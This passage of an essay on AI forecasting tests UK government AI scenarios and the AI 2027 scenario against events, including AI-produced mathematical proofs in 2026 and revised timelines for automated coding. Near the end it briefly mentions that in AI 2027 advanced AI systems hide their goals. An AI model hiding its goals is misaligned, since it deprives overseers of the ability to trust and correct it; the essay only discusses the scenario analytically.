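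The Government Office for Science also makes some judgements of likelihood when it expects market concentration to continue and sets a plausible range for each variable.

However, there are good reasons not to assign a probability to a whole scenario. The five British scenarios aren't mutually exclusive, and the real future could combine parts of several, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%. They also assume that the British government does nothing new, which is very unlikely. And the probabilities might have been badly wrong. If officials in 2022 had relied on superforecasters, who gave a probability of 1% on a question about AGI existing by 2030, the officials might have dropped the most urgent futures from their planning.

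Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to choose and organise scenarios, and they advise planners not to spend time debating precise probabilities. They also want conditional forecasts, such as separate estimates of the chance of a disaster with and without a particular law. A minister might be able to judge from these whether the law would reduce the risk, but couldn't from a single estimate of, say, 20%.

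A reasonable compromise is to give rough probabilities for single variables and signposts, but not for complete stories. For example, experts could estimate the chance that by 2028 AI will complete software projects lasting several weeks. They would find out within two years how good the estimate was, and officials would have something better than their own guesses.

### The 2023 British scenarios against events

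A scenario isn't wrong just because it doesn't happen, but people who publish a set of scenarios make two claims that events can contradict. The first is that the variables they chose matter, and the second is that the values cover the plausible range. The second claim can be too easy to meet, because almost nothing could fall outside a range that runs from no progress to superintelligence.

The 2023 British scenarios anticipated politics and markets better than they anticipated capability. In the lowest-capability scenario, AI Disappoints, AI improves more slowly than many people expected, and investors start looking for the next big development. By 2026 this was a poor description of where AI was heading. The largest technology companies had more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and AI had gone from limited reasoning to completing software tasks that take people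 hours. A slump could still come before 2030, but it would start from a much higher level of capability. The Government Office for Science had warned that parts of the scenarios might soon become outdated.

The office said it revised the scenarios partly because the United States had moved from a focus on safety to a focus on growth, and because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that cost far less to train than its Western competitors. The 2023 scenarios were compatible with the American change, since none scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation. The expectation in them that a few large companies would dominate the frontier for the next few years also held up.

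The office judged that its 2023 variables still captured the main uncertainties, but it rewrote every narrative. This suggests that variables stay useful longer than the values analysts give them, though the office was assessing its own work. Some of its 2023 advice, such as teaching people to use AI safely, also still applies, but this is weaker evidence for the scenarios because such advice would be sensible in almost any future.

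### The 2026 floor and the autumn's mathematics

There is a clearer test of the 2026 set. At its lowest capability level for 2030, AI supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". The office published the set on 15 June 2026, and less than three months later OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

OpenAI used an unreleased model and as many as 10,000 AI agents to produce a computer-checkable formal proof in 88 hours, according to TechSpot. Scientific American noted that this was only the second time anyone had solved a Millennium problem.

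The extent of the AI's autonomy is partly in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegations. Fortune (2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge had found a strikingly similar solution to one part of the problem but had no proof of the whole. They had also used several AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if Buckmaster is right about the origin of the idea, AI agents developed it into a full proof.

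The Riemann proof is a weaker example of autonomy. Alpöge found it with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of code. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed every step within a day, using several proof-checking programs. Alpöge describes guiding the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

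Events in the autumn therefore contradicted the lowest level as written, at least for mathematics. The rest of its description may still be accurate for 2030. At that level, AI also struggles with long, open-ended tasks and can't learn continuously once in use, and a proof isn't evidence enough to rule out either limitation. Mathematicians had already stated the problem precisely and a computer could check the answer, whereas biologists often have neither a precisely stated problem nor a way to check answers by computer.

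The office could fix the two scenarios at this level, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, with a small edit. Both already have AI outperforming experts in fields where a computer can check the results, such as software and cybersecurity. The office could add mathematics to those fields and make the sentence about breakthroughs apply only to other sciences. Until then, a research funder who uses Slow Burn as the cautious case would be planning around a limit that AI has already passed.

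### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, follows a single path month by month until it splits into two endings near the end. In the scenario, an American company automates coding in early 2027, uses AI to speed up its research and has superintelligence by the end of that year. This was close to what its authors thought most likely, though some of them already expected these events to come later when they published it.

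The story gives dates, which makes it easier to check than the British scenarios. In early 2026 its authors graded the part that covered 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In the story, AI matches the best human coders in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, this would take about 35 months, until around March 2028.

In December 2025 the authors published a new model that put fully automated coding about three years later than their previous one, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In spring 2026 they moved their dates earlier again. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI assistance. This finding bears directly on their lowered estimate of how much AI would speed up research. In the scenario,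 AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. METR measured something different, but such an acceleration no longer looks far-fetched.

The story's most dramatic events, including China's theft of a leading American model in February 2027, are set on dates that have not yet arrived. Even if several of them fail to happen, the part about AI speeding up AI research could still be right. Similarly, a correct date for automated coding would be little evidence that the resulting systems hide their goals, as they do in the story. Readers can check each step separately instead of judging the whole story at once.

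The revisions matter most for policies that take a long time to prepare. A government that needs three years to set up an inspection agency would have been too late under the original dates but just in time under the December 2025 dates.
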